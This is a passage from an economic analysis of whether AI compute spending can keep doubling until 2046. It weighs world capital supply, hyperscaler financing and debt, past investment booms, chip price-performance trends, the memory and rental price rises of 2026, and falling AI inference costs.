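Bloom and colleagues' data end in 2014, before the AI boom, but company accounts allow a rough update. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML together spent about $10 billion on research in 2020 and $24 billion in 2024. If wages rose 4% a year, their research effort doubled in those four years. The price-performance of AI chips has lately improved by 49% a year, compared with 30% over the longer run, so its growth rate rose by roughly half. Research productivity would then have fallen by about a quarter, or 7% a year,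 which is almost exactly the historical rate.

The match depends on which companies are counted. Intel spent more on research in 2020 than the other three combined, and its budget has grown slowly since. With Intel included, effort rose by only about half and research productivity did not fall. Nvidia's budget also pays for software and networking equipment. The recent figures are therefore consistent with anything from no decline in research productivity to one that matches the earlier decline.

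A larger uncertainty is whether the same kind of chip can provide the next ten doublings. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that chip technology could improve about 100-fold within the current paradigm and about a million-fold before reaching a physical limit on the energy efficiency of ordinary computing. A 100-fold improvement is between six and seven doublings. To reach ten through better chips alone, researchers would have to bring a new technology into mass production before 2046.

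*Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science, notes that physical limits and rising research costs are hard to separate in the history of Moore's law. As transistors approach those limits, each improvement takes more work, so *β* could rise well above 0.2 long before progress stops. A new technology might lower *β* again, because its easiest improvements would still be available. But companies would have to pay for research on the replacement while they were still improving silicon, so for a time they would need two sets of researchers.

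## How much capital the world can supply

If price-performance improves by 30% a year, ten more doublings would increase annual spending on compute from about $1 trillion to $5.4 trillion by 2046. Companies would have to raise that money from the world's saving, most of which already pays for houses, roads, power stations and factories.

### World saving and investment

The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2026) put world output at $118.2 trillion in 2025 and projected $126.3 trillion for 2026 and $158.4 trillion for 2031. About 26% of output goes into gross fixed investment, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, machines and software. For 2026 that comes to roughly $33 trillion. World saving, the income that people, companies and governments do not consume, must be about as large, because saving funds every dollar of investment worldwide.

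The $1 trillion that AI companies will invest in 2026 is 3% of that pool, and about as much as all of Germany invested in 2024. Paintmaps' *Gross fixed capital formation (current US$) (World)* lists World Bank figures for 2024 of $6.29 trillion for the United States, $1.16 trillion for India and $972 billion for Germany.

The share of output that the world invests has barely changed in half a century. The World Bank series in IndexMundi's *World*, which also counts changes in inventories, starts at $817 billion in 1970, about 27% of world output. Investment has since grown about fortyfold in current dollars, or just under 7% a year, because output and prices grew. If the share stays at 26%, the IMF's projections imply investment of about $41 trillion in 2031, or growth of 4.6% a year before adjusting for inflation.

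AI spending can therefore keep outgrowing the world economy only if it displaces other investment or consumption. World investment is set to rise by about $1.7 trillion a year until 2031. The hyperscalers alone raised their capital expenditure by about $360 billion in 2026, equal to about a fifth of that annual increase.

Other borrowers cut back when prices and interest rates rise. According to *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), an account of the IMF's October outlook in the Chinese newspaper 中国证券报, spending on chips, data centres and power has already increased demand for building services, land, energy and skilled labour but has not yet brought any broad gain in productivity. The IMF added that central banks may have to tighten policy further if technology investment and commodity prices keep pushing up inflation. Higher interest rates would make data centres more expensive to finance,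 but they would also discourage homebuilders and other borrowers, freeing some workers and materials for AI.

Governments want to borrow the same savings. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, warned in October that global public debt was close to its highest level since the Second World War and might soon exceed 100% of world output.

The money also has to reach the countries where companies build data centres. More than half of AI investment takes place in the United States. Total investment there is modest by world standards, at 21.6% of GDP in 2024 according to Trading Economics' *United States*, but the country saves even less, and foreigners cover the difference. The IMF expects a net $1.2 trillion of foreign capital to flow into the country in 2026, while developing Asia, chiefly China, sends about $640 billion abroad. The American boom therefore depends partly on foreigners'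 willingness to keep buying American shares and bonds.

### What AI takes now

Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) is the most complete count of current spending. It starts with the $794 billion that analysts expect American hyperscalers to spend this year and subtracts what they spent in 2022, because Goldman's analysts think nearly all the increase since then has gone into AI. It then adds spending by important private companies, other listed companies with AI businesses, and firms outside the United States. It leaves out leases where possible to avoid counting the same hardware twice.

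Goldman puts AI investment in 2026 at $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. It checked this figure against suppliers' profits and against government and trade statistics, and both methods gave roughly the same total. It estimates all AI investment since 2022 at $1.8 trillion, so more than half falls in 2026.

Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* provides the longest consistent series for measuring growth. It covers all capital expenditure by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, including assets that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. It also includes new finance leases, under which a company takes equipment now and pays for it over several years. By this measure, spending has grown 70% a year since early 2023 and reached nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025.

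Forecasts for the rest of the decade are hard to compare because they cover different companies and assets. investingLive (2026) reports Goldman's June forecast for the whole industry. S&P Global, a financial data and credit rating company, has published two sets of figures. The first, from its research arm, adds up analysts' forecasts for the same five companies that Epoch tracks, and is reported by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). The second, from its rating agency, also includes SpaceX, and appears in S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) and EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible*.

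| Forecast | Companies | Spending counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | AI companies worldwide | Capital expenditure, mostly the part above its 2022 level | 0.9% of world output in 2026, 1.3% in 2027, 1.4% in 2028 |
| Goldman's June forecast, from investingLive | Whole industry | Data centres, power and computing capacity | $7.6 trillion over five years to 2030 |
| S&P's research arm, from 金融界 | Five hyperscalers | All capital expenditure | $5.8 trillion for 2026–2030 |
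| S&P Global Ratings | The five and SpaceX | All capital expenditure | Over $1.3 trillion by 2027 |
| S&P's rating agency, from EconoTimes | The same six | Data centres and other AI-related assets | Over $7 trillion for 2025–2030 |

Goldman's $7.6 trillion averages about $1.5 trillion a year, or 1.1% of world output over the period. Such totals quickly become outdated. In December 2025, *Financing the AI Supercycle*, a chart collection from the Japanese bank MUFG, put the five hyperscalers' 2026 spending at about $600 billion, a quarter below current estimates. According to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*, S&P said in a 2026 report that it did not expect the five to reach $1 trillion a year until 2029.

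None of these forecasts has spending growing 70% a year until 2030, and the world could not supply the money for much longer than that. At 70% growth, $1 trillion would reach the $33 trillion that the whole world now invests in

ln 33 / ln 1.7 ≈ 6.6 years.

Even with world investment growing by 4.6% a year, AI spending at this pace would equal all of it after 7.2 years. AI would take a tenth of all investment after about two and a half years and 5% of world output in under four. The boom must therefore slow by about 2030, even if lead times stay short and investors stay enthusiastic. Ten doublings require much slower growth, however. With price-performance improving by 30% a year, spending has to grow by only 9% a year.

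### Where the money comes from

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for data centres with cash from their other businesses. Epoch AI found that the five companies' operating cash flow grew 23% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while their cash capital expenditure grew 70% a year. On those trends, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Fitting the trends from a different starting date moves the crossover by about a quarter in either direction.

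On Epoch's trends, capital expenditure already exceeds operating cash flow at Oracle, and will exceed it at Amazon in 2026, at Alphabet and Meta in 2027, and at Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. CTech reports that Oracle's capital expenditure rose from 47% of its operating cash flow in fiscal 2022 to 174% in fiscal 2026. Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30% to $148.5 billion in the year to March 2026, but only $1.2 billion was left after capital expenditure.

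S&P's research arm found in December that analysts now expect the five companies' combined capital expenditure to exceed their combined operating cash flow in fiscal 2026, 2027 and 2028. After the latest quarterly results, analysts raised their spending forecasts for those years by $189 billion but their cash-flow forecasts by only $102 billion. They expect net debt (debt minus cash) to be $311 billion in fiscal 2027 and $285 billion in fiscal 2028. The 2028 figure is twice what they forecast in August.

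For companies this profitable, $311 billion is a small debt. If the five bring in about as much cash as they spend, they generate roughly $750 billion a year and could repay the debt with about five months' cash flow. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) similarly says that the boom has not yet developed the kind of financing that made the dot-com build-out fragile. It identifies the main risk as a switch from cash to debt before returns justify the spending.

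That switch could happen quickly. If capital expenditure and operating cash flow both start at $770 billion in 2026 and follow Epoch's trends, the shortfall would be about $360 billion in 2027 and $1.1 trillion in 2028, the latter nearly as much as all the net foreign capital that flows into the United States. Channelwise reports that S&P's rating agency expects all six companies in its study to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. Even a recovery by 2029 requires capital expenditure to grow much more slowly than it has.

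Companies have several ways to fill the gap. FactSet (2026) describes the five hyperscalers turning to bonds, new shares and large leases. American hyperscalers issued $115 billion of debt in the first quarter of 2026, The DESK reports, compared with $70 billion in all of 2025. For data centres worldwide, MUFG expected the money for 2025 to 2028 to come from these sources:

| Source | Amount | Share |
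|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' cash flow | $1.4 trillion | 48% |
| Private credit | $800 billion | 28% |
| Corporate debt | $200 billion | 7% |
| Securitised credit (bonds backed by pools of loans or leases) | $150 billion | 5% |
| Other capital | $350 billion | 12% |

Private credit consists of loans that investment funds make directly to companies, outside the banks and the bond market. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), found that such loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, nearly 8% of all private credit loans. It estimated that these loans could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030.

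MUFG's figure of $800 billion is higher and comes sooner. It would be more than a third of the $2.2 trillion that private credit funds manage. Pension funds and insurers could put more money into these funds, but private credit at its present scale could not cover a shortfall of $1 trillion a year for long.

The BIS economists also noticed that lenders and shareholders seem to disagree about AI. Private credit funds charge AI companies 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charge other borrowers, which suggests that they regard AI as an ordinary risk. Share prices, however, imply extraordinary profits. The economists argue that either lenders are underestimating the danger or shareholders are overestimating future earnings. Lenders have more reason to worry about a failed investment, since they get no share of the profits if it succeeds.

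Much of the borrowing does not appear as debt in company accounts. Ma (2026), in *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can't last forever*, put this hidden borrowing at $1.65 trillion in July, more than five times the net debt that analysts forecast for 2027. It can include leases on data centres, promises to buy electricity, and guarantees that a company will cover a lender's losses. Not all of these obligations are equivalent to a bond, because a company gets the use of a data centre in return for its lease payments, but it has to keep paying even if customers leave.

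Rating agencies set a rough limit on how much debt and similar commitments a company can take on. 鲍's *标普罕见拉响AI基建信用警报* describes the limits in S&P's credit report. Microsoft could carry commitments equal to about one year of earnings (before interest, tax and depreciation) without endangering its very high rating. Oracle's limit is 4.5 times earnings, but its rating is already on the lowest step of investment grade. One more downgrade would turn about $117 billion of its bonds into junk, which many funds are not allowed to hold. Amazon's rating could come under pressure around 2027 unless its profits rise or its spending slows.

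None of the six companies has published a figure for the return on its AI investment, so S&P had to assume, as its base case, that they know what they are doing. It also warns that the companies are closely tied through loans, guarantees and shareholdings, so a default by one could hurt the others at the same time.

The cloud companies' future income is concentrated too. Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon have signed contracts for $2.5 trillion of future sales, and S&P's research arm found that Anthropic and OpenAI account for 40% of that. Lenders to the cloud companies are therefore relying indirectly on the revenue of two young AI labs.

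### Share prices and outside money

Some shareholders already doubt that companies should spend more than they bring in. CTech reports that they seem most worried about Oracle, whose shares had fallen 36% since the start of 2026 and whose free cash flow had turned negative. David Russell, head of market strategy at the broker TradeStation, warned that rising earnings may not justify the investment if it uses up a company's cash.

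Despite these doubts, analysts have not yet lowered their spending forecasts for the five hyperscalers, and they raised them again in the autumn. Microsoft and Alphabet can pay for most of what they build with their own cash, so a lower share price would not stop them. A lower share price matters more to companies that need outside money, such as the AI labs and Oracle. Oracle planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion from debt and new shares.

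A general fall in AI shares could hurt the rest of the economy. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reports that the IMF's forecasts already assume a more moderate AI boom. One IMF official named a correction in AI shares and rising bond yields among the risks. Both could happen at once, since higher yields make borrowing more expensive just as companies need to borrow more.

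### Earlier investment booms

Goldman finds that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP. AI investment in the United States is 1.8% of GDP in 2026, and Goldman forecasts that it will reach 2.8% in 2028, a large share but within the range of those earlier peaks.

Railways probably took a larger share of GDP than any other new technology. British railway investment peaked at about 7% of GDP in 1847, after Parliament had approved thousands of miles of new line. Investors had bought shares with a small deposit and owed the rest in instalments as construction went ahead. Then a poor harvest forced Britain to pay for imported grain in gold, and the Bank of England raised its interest rate to 8%. Many shareholders could not pay their instalments, share prices collapsed, and companies abandoned a large part of the planned network. By 1850 investment had fallen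 by more than half.

The American railway boom ended in a similar way. In 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed because it could not sell enough bonds for a new line to the Pacific. Railway companies laid about 7,400 miles of track in 1872 and fewer than 2,000 in 1875.

American telecoms companies invested about $120 billion in 2000, or 1.2% of GDP, much of it borrowed. They ran short of customers while they could still borrow. Each had built its fibre-optic network to serve a large share of the market, but the market grew more slowly than expected. Prices fell, and the companies could not pay their debts. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, and by 2003 the industry's capital expenditure had fallen to about half its peak.

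Housing was a much larger boom, although it involved no new technology. Americans spent about 6.6% of GDP on building and improving homes in 2005. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from 1% in 2004 to 5.25% in 2006, and house prices stopped rising. Borrowers who had counted on refinancing their mortgages began to default, and lenders withdrew. By 2010, spending on building and improving homes had fallen to about 2.5% of GDP.

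S&P Global argues that a boom turns when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it, which fits all these cases. Financing costs rose first for railways and housing, while in telecoms the returns disappeared. The country had not reached the limit of its savings in any of these cases. Lenders could likewise decline to fund AI in 2035 even if the world has plenty of capital.

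The BIS comparison also includes two larger booms, in Japanese commercial property in the 1980s and Australian mining after 2005. Relative to the economy, both grew by more than five times as much as American investment in data centres and chip factories, which had risen to about 1% of GDP by mid-2025. When past booms ended, GDP growth slowed by more than a percentage point on average, and the slowdown was largest after the dot-com boom even though that boom was fairly small. Aldasoro and colleagues found little evidence that investment booms raise growth for years afterwards.

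Their 1% figure is already out of date, and so is their projection that American data-centre spending would be between 0.8% and 1.3% of GDP in five years. Goldman's figure for 2026 is 1.8%. It covers somewhat different assets, but the difference is too small to explain the gap.

History offers less reassurance about twenty more years of AI spending than about the next two, because AI hardware wears out much sooner than railways or houses. The BIS economists cite a rule of thumb that computing equipment makes up three quarters of a data centre's cost. Because that equipment would need repeated replacement, ten doublings would require spending to stay near its peak for as long as people want the computing power.

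The figures for earlier booms are also shares of one country's output, while a ceiling for AI has to be a share of the world's. This matters because AI investment is concentrated in the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output but hosts 58% of AI investment. If it kept that 58% share, AI spending of 2% of world output would put American AI investment at about 4.5% of the country's GDP, near the top of Goldman's historical range. Spending of 5% would put it at about 11%, well above British railways in 1847, so a boom of that size would have to spread to many more countries.

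The world already sustains heavy investment in energy. Companies and governments invest about $3.3 trillion a year, nearly 3% of world output, in oil and gas fields, power stations, grids and other energy assets. But everyone already needs energy, and customers pay several trillion dollars a year for it. AI would need customers who spend on a similar scale before investors treated putting 3% of world output into it as normal.

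### Ten doublings under three ceilings

Goldman's historical range suggests ceilings of 2% and 5% of world output for AI capital expenditure in 2046. A ceiling of 1%, slightly above today's level, applies if the boom passes and spending then grows only with the economy.

Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) puts world economic growth at 3.5% for 2025, 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. If world output grew 3% a year after inflation, it would rise from $126.3 trillion to about $228 trillion by 2046, in today's dollars. (The revenue calculation for 2046 started from a slightly lower estimate of present output.) The three ceilings would then be worth about $2.3 trillion, $4.6 trillion and $11.4 trillion.

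The table compares these spending ceilings with the spending required at each rate of improvement in price-performance. The numbers in brackets show how many times yearly purchases of compute could double within each ceiling.

| Yearly gain in price-performance | Annual bill in 2046 | Share of world output | Fits under 1%? | Fits under 2%? | Fits under 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,024 trillion | 449% | No (1.2) | No (2.2) | No (3.5) |
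| 10% | $152 trillion | 67% | No (3.9) | No (4.9) | No (6.3) |
| 20% | $27 trillion | 12% | No (6.5) | No (7.5) | No (8.8) |
| 30% | $5.4 trillion | 2.4% | No (8.8) | No (9.8) | Yes (11.1) |
| 41% | about $1 trillion | 0.4% | Yes (11.2) | Yes (12.2) | Yes (13.5) |

At 30%, the cost of ten doublings would slightly exceed the 2% ceiling, so keeping to it would delay the tenth by about six months. AI spending would reach about 9% of the world's investment in 2046. If it rose steadily to that level, it would average 1.6% of world output over the twenty years. That is a large but plausible commitment, smaller than the world's current one to energy.

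At 20%, the cost would take up nearly half of the world's investment, which no plausible source of finance could provide while people also kept building homes and power stations. Under the highest ceiling, capital would still cover almost nine doublings, so a shortage would delay the tenth rather than stop progress early on.

Each ceiling can also be expressed as the slowest improvement in price-performance that would allow ten doublings:

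| Ceiling | Spending growth per year | Price-performance gain needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of world output | 4.2% | 36% |
| 2% of world output | 7.9% | 31% |
| 5% of world output | 12.9% | 25% |

Raising the ceiling fivefold lowers the required annual gain by only 11 percentage points. The recent gain of 49% a year is enough under all three ceilings, but the longer-run average of 30% is enough only under the highest. A gain below 25% is too small even if AI takes as large a share of world output as the biggest earlier technologies took of their own countries' output.

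The IMF's growth figures give poorer, faster-growing countries more weight than their share of dollar output, so 3% may be slightly too high for a total in dollars. At 2.5% growth, world output would be about $207 trillion in 2046, and every yes or no in the table would stay the same.

AI could raise the dollar value of these ceilings by making the world much richer. In an IMF scenario where AI investment earns high returns, world output is 0.6% higher by 2029 than in the IMF's main forecast. That is worth about $0.9 trillion a year, but a 2% ceiling would allow only about $17 billion more AI spending. For the 20% row to fit under the 5% ceiling, world output would have to grow by about 7.5% a year for twenty years.

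## Whether computation keeps getting cheaper

Even if spending on AI could reach 5% of world output, ten doublings would require price-performance to improve by about 25% a year. If it improved by 10% a year instead of 30%, the cost in 2046 would be about 28 times higher, whereas raising the spending ceiling from 1% to 5% of world output would allow only five times as much spending.

### Two measurements

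The estimate of 30% a year comes from a 2024 Epoch AI study that compared leading data-centre chips at their release. The study adjusted for inflation and priced each chip at one eighth of the price of an eight-chip Nvidia server, so the figure includes the server and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives nearly the same rate over a longer period. It reports that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year.

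The newer estimate of 49% a year covers 24 chips from 2023 to 2025 and gives more weight to those on which buyers spent more. Epoch AI puts the 90% confidence interval at 36% to 66%. After twenty years, the cost of the same amount of computation would differ 54-fold between the two ends of that interval.

Performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Because the twelve quarters of data contain only one such jump, the fitted rate depends heavily on when it happened. Between the first quarter and the last, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, or 40% a year.

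Part of that gain depends on how one counts operations, because chips run faster when they work with shorter, less precise numbers. Epoch corrects for this by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision scores no higher.

The correction works less well for the GB300, which accounted for more than half of spending at the end of 2025. According to Nvidia's specifications, the GB300 is 1.5 times as fast as the GB200 at 4 bits but no faster at 8 bits. Counting it at its 8-bit speed lowers the growth between the first and last quarters to about 31% a year.

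The older figure of 30% is a better starting point for a forecast than 49% because it covers a longer period and includes the server. Neither figure covers the price rises of 2026.

### Where the gains came from

Nvidia's specifications let us roughly divide the gains in speed among their sources, much as Moore did for transistor counts in 1975. The table compares three of Nvidia's leading chips.

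| Source of higher speed | P100 (2016) to H100 (2022) | H100 to GB200 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| More transistors per square millimetre | 3.9 times | 1.3 times |
| More silicon per chip | 1.3 times | 2.0 times |
| More arithmetic per transistor, at the same precision | 8.9 times | about 1 time |
| **Total at the same precision** | **47 times** | **2.5 times** |
| Further gain from halving precision | 2 times | 2 times |

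The largest gain came from specialised design. The P100 was still largely a graphics chip, whereas the H100 has blocks called tensor cores that only multiply matrices, the main operation in AI. Engineers could make that change only once, and the GB200 does no more arithmetic per transistor than the H100.

Epoch AI finds little or no room to lower precision further, now that common number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Even if AI could run on single bits, going from 4 bits to 1 would be only two more halvings.

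Most of the latest gain came from packaging more silicon together. A GB200 contains two pieces of silicon, each about as large as a lithography machine can print. Engineers can join more pieces, but the manufacturer still has to make each one.

Adding silicon has been a cheap way to add speed because silicon is a tiny part of a chip's price. About 60 chips the size of an H100 fit on one wafer, so at $17,000 a wafer, the silicon for each chip costs roughly $300 before accounting for defects. Epoch's 2025 price for a finished H100 is $26,000. Epoch's figures imply that a GB200 costs about 1.4 times as much, for 2.5 times the performance.

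The most expensive component is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Faster memory makes a chip more useful without raising its peak speed, so standard measures of price-performance don't include this gain. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold on an index that also counts memory and communication between chips.

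Buyers could also get more computing power for their money if chip designers earned less. Epoch AI estimates that the components of AI chips from four designers cost about $53 billion in 2025, when buyers worldwide spent $196 billion on AI chips. If the price fell to the cost of components, a dollar would buy about 3.7 times as much computing power, or nearly two doublings. That is an upper limit, because the difference also pays for the designers' research.

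Google already avoids most of this margin by designing its own chips. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e provides 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, but Epoch prices the TPU at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners. An outside customer would probably pay more. If buyers moved half their spending from GB300s to chips that matched the TPU's performance per dollar, overall price-performance would see a one-time gain of about 0.8 of a doubling.

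### Transistors have stopped getting cheaper

Shrinking transistors has been the most dependable source of progress, because chipmakers could do it repeatedly. In the 1980s and 1990s, it cut the cost of a transistor by about 21% a year. Chipmakers still fit more transistors on each wafer, but wafer prices have risen about as fast.

The table uses density gains that TSMC announced. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated the first two wafer prices, and the other two come from press reports.

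| TSMC process | Start of production | Price of a wafer | Density compared with the previous row | Change in cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-nanometre | 2018 | $9,300 | | |
| 5-nanometre | 2020 | $17,000 | 1.84 times | −1% |
| 3-nanometre | 2022 | $20,000 | 1.3 times | −10% |
| 2-nanometre | 2025 | $30,000 | 1.15 times | +30% |

By these figures, a transistor cost about 17% more in 2025 than in 2018. After inflation, its cost fell by around 1% a year. The density gain for the 5-nanometre process applies only to logic circuits. A chip's built-in memory cells shrink less, and did not shrink at all between TSMC's 5-nanometre process and the main version of its 3-nanometre process.

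Some of the increase reflects TSMC's higher profit margin, and the prices of new processes usually fall as yields improve. Even so, the trend is very different from the one that made computing cheap in the past century.

Price-performance has kept improving because of the other sources in the previous table, and because AI chips sell for much more than their silicon costs. It cannot keep improving this way for ten doublings. If components stopped getting cheaper per unit of computing power, lower margins could provide at most the two doublings above.

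Shrinking itself may be nearly over. The 2022 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, in which engineers from across the industry set out what they expect chips to look like, has the spacing between the finest wires falling from 24 nanometres in 2022 to 16 in 2028. It then stays at 16 until the forecast ends in 2037. The spacing between transistor gates falls only from 42 to 38 nanometres after 2028. (Names such as "2-nanometre" no longer describe any actual dimension on the chip.)

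### Stacking transistors

After 2028 the roadmap relies on stacking transistors in layers, with two layers projected for 2031, four for 2034 and six for 2037. Together with slightly closer gates, this would put about 6.6 times as many transistors on each square millimetre in 2037 as in 2028, a gain of 23% a year.

Flash memory is an encouraging precedent. Its makers began selling chips with 24 layers in 2013 and now build chips with more than 300, which made storage much cheaper even though the cells stopped shrinking. They can do this by depositing many layers and then etching holes through the whole stack at once. Logic circuits are too varied for that method, so manufacturers must print and wire much of each layer separately. Heat is also harder to remove from the middle of a stack.

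The saving therefore depends on the cost of each extra layer. The next table compares the cost per transistor in 2037 with that in 2028, assuming the roadmap's densities are right and yields do not fall.

| Cost of each extra layer, relative to the first | Cost of six layers | Gain in transistors per dollar, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 times | 1% |
| 60% | 4 times | 6% |
| 20% | 2 times | 14% |

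Stacking alone would not provide the necessary 25% a year in any of these cases. Designers would have to get the rest from better memory, cheaper packaging and circuits that waste less time moving data. They may well get some of it, because AI chips are a young product and most were designed for models that have since changed. A chip built for one type of model could do more useful work per transistor, but it could lose its value if developers switched to another type.

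Electricity is less likely to hold back price-performance. Epoch AI reports that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so the power needed for each dollar of chips has stayed roughly constant.

A few more good years would help less than one might expect. Suppose price-performance improves by 40% a year until 2031, while designers use up their remaining one-time gains, and then slows:

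| Yearly gain after 2031 | Total gain by 2046 | Annual bill in 2046 | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 275 times | $3.7 trillion | 1.6% |
| 25% | 153 times | $6.7 trillion | 2.9% |
| 20% | 83 times | $12 trillion | 5.4% |
| 10% | 22 times | $46 trillion | 20% |

For spending to stay below 5% of world output, price-performance would have to keep improving by about 21% a year from 2031 to 2046. That is slower than the historical average, but faster than stacking alone can deliver and much faster than the recent fall in cost per transistor.

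### The price rises of 2026

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen about 30% that year, and considered Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. A customer's dollar therefore bought about 23% less computing power. Hardware progress at its normal rate of 30% a year would take one year to make up for that.

Later prices do not show clearly whether the rise continued. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of transactions put the price of an H100 at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. This gap is about as large as the whole increase Epoch reported.

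Rental prices for newer chips also moved in different directions. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the implied price of the B200 in late November at $9.52 an hour and that of the B300 at $10.85. A B200 rented at $9.52 for every hour of the year would bring in about $83,000, more than twice what it probably cost. Few customers with long contracts are likely to be paying that much.

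The rental price of the H100 looks more sustainable. Suppose its owner pays $26,000 for the chip and as much again for its share of the server, network and building, and wants to recover the money over four years with a 15% return. The owner would need to charge about $2.20 an hour, including around 10 cents for electricity. The October price was a quarter higher, but the difference would almost disappear if the chip were idle a fifth of the time. The lower prices before the increase may not have covered the cost of new hardware, so some of the increase could last.

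Memory prices rose much more. WSTS expects memory sales of $1.02 trillion in 2026, about 4.5 times the 2025 level, and manufacturers cannot expand production nearly that fast. Micron, one of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory, expected the industry to ship about 20% more bits in 2026. If that was right, the average price of a bit rose about 3.7-fold, and the same memory would have sold for about $275 billion at 2025 prices. Higher prices would account for the remaining $745 billion, nearly three quarters of 2026 sales.

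The average price of memory per bit has risen 3.7-fold, but not every buyer pays that much more for the same product. The average also rises when AI companies buy a larger share of memory, because they use high-bandwidth memory, which costs several times as much per bit as ordinary memory. Even if shipments grew by 30%, the average price would still have risen 3.4-fold.

Past booms suggest that most of the increase in memory prices will be temporary. Memory makers tend to build too few factories when prices are low and too many when prices are high. Sales fell by about a third in 2019 and by nearly as much in 2023, each time after a boom. This shortage may last longer. Epoch AI notes that in December 2025 a Micron executive called it the most significant gap between supply and demand in 25 years. New factories also take years to build, but today's prices give all the memory makers a strong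 reason to build them.

A smaller part of the increase may be permanent. High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory, so the industry needs more factory space to supply the same number of bits. Memory cells are also hard to shrink, as their makers found between 1995 and 2015.

If memory is half of an AI chip's component cost, it is about 13% of what buyers pay for the chip. Trebling the price of memory would then raise the chip's price by about 27%, offsetting roughly a year of progress.

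The bill in 2046 depends on whether price-performance recovers. A shortage that ends by 2030 would hardly affect it. If computing stayed 30% more expensive permanently but then improved at the usual pace, the effect over twenty years would be the same as lowering the yearly gain from 30% to 28%. A permanent slowdown in memory improvement would be much worse, and we cannot tell from one year of high prices whether that has begun.

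### Why cheaper AI answers are a different measure

The cost of getting a particular result from AI has fallen far faster than the cost of computation. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that it has fallen by an average of 13-fold a year over the past five years. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five tests in mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

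If this 13-fold annual improvement continued for twenty years, the spending formula would imply that the world could buy 1,024 times as much computing power for about five millionths of a cent. This result is absurd because the formula requires the price of an operation, while AI answers have become cheaper mostly because models use fewer operations to produce them.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) separated the causes in *The Price of Progress*. On the same science test, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year among the models that offered the best value. For open-weight models, which any company can download and run, it fell 4.6-fold. Competition keeps the price of these models close to the cost of running them, so the 4.6-fold fall should mostly reflect better technology. The researchers divided that figure by the improvement in hardware and were left with a gain of about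 threefold a year from better algorithms.

Gundlach and colleagues make a small error in the division by reading Epoch's 30% as a fall in cost, which would mean 43% more computation per dollar, instead of as 30% more computation per dollar. Correcting this raises the contribution of algorithms from 3.2-fold to 3.5-fold a year. The margin of error is much larger than this correction, as the 90% interval for the 5.3-fold figure runs from 2.4 to 11.5.

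On a logarithmic scale, hardware improvements of 30% to 49% a year explain only 10% to 16% of a 13-fold annual fall in prices. The rest comes from better algorithms, smaller models and lower profit margins. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that investors may also have subsidised prices, since many AI companies lose money.

The 13-fold rate also applies only to a fixed level of performance, and customers keep moving to better models. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Gundlach and colleagues find that running the best available model on their tests became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because these models are larger and reason for longer.

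Zhu (2026), in *A Quality-Adjusted Price Index for AI Services*, found a much slower fall, with the quality-adjusted price of AI services roughly halving in a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models used enough extra tokens (the pieces of text that AI companies charge for) to outweigh the lower price of each token. Even this estimate is uncertain, since leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the yearly price trend by a factor of about 1.6.

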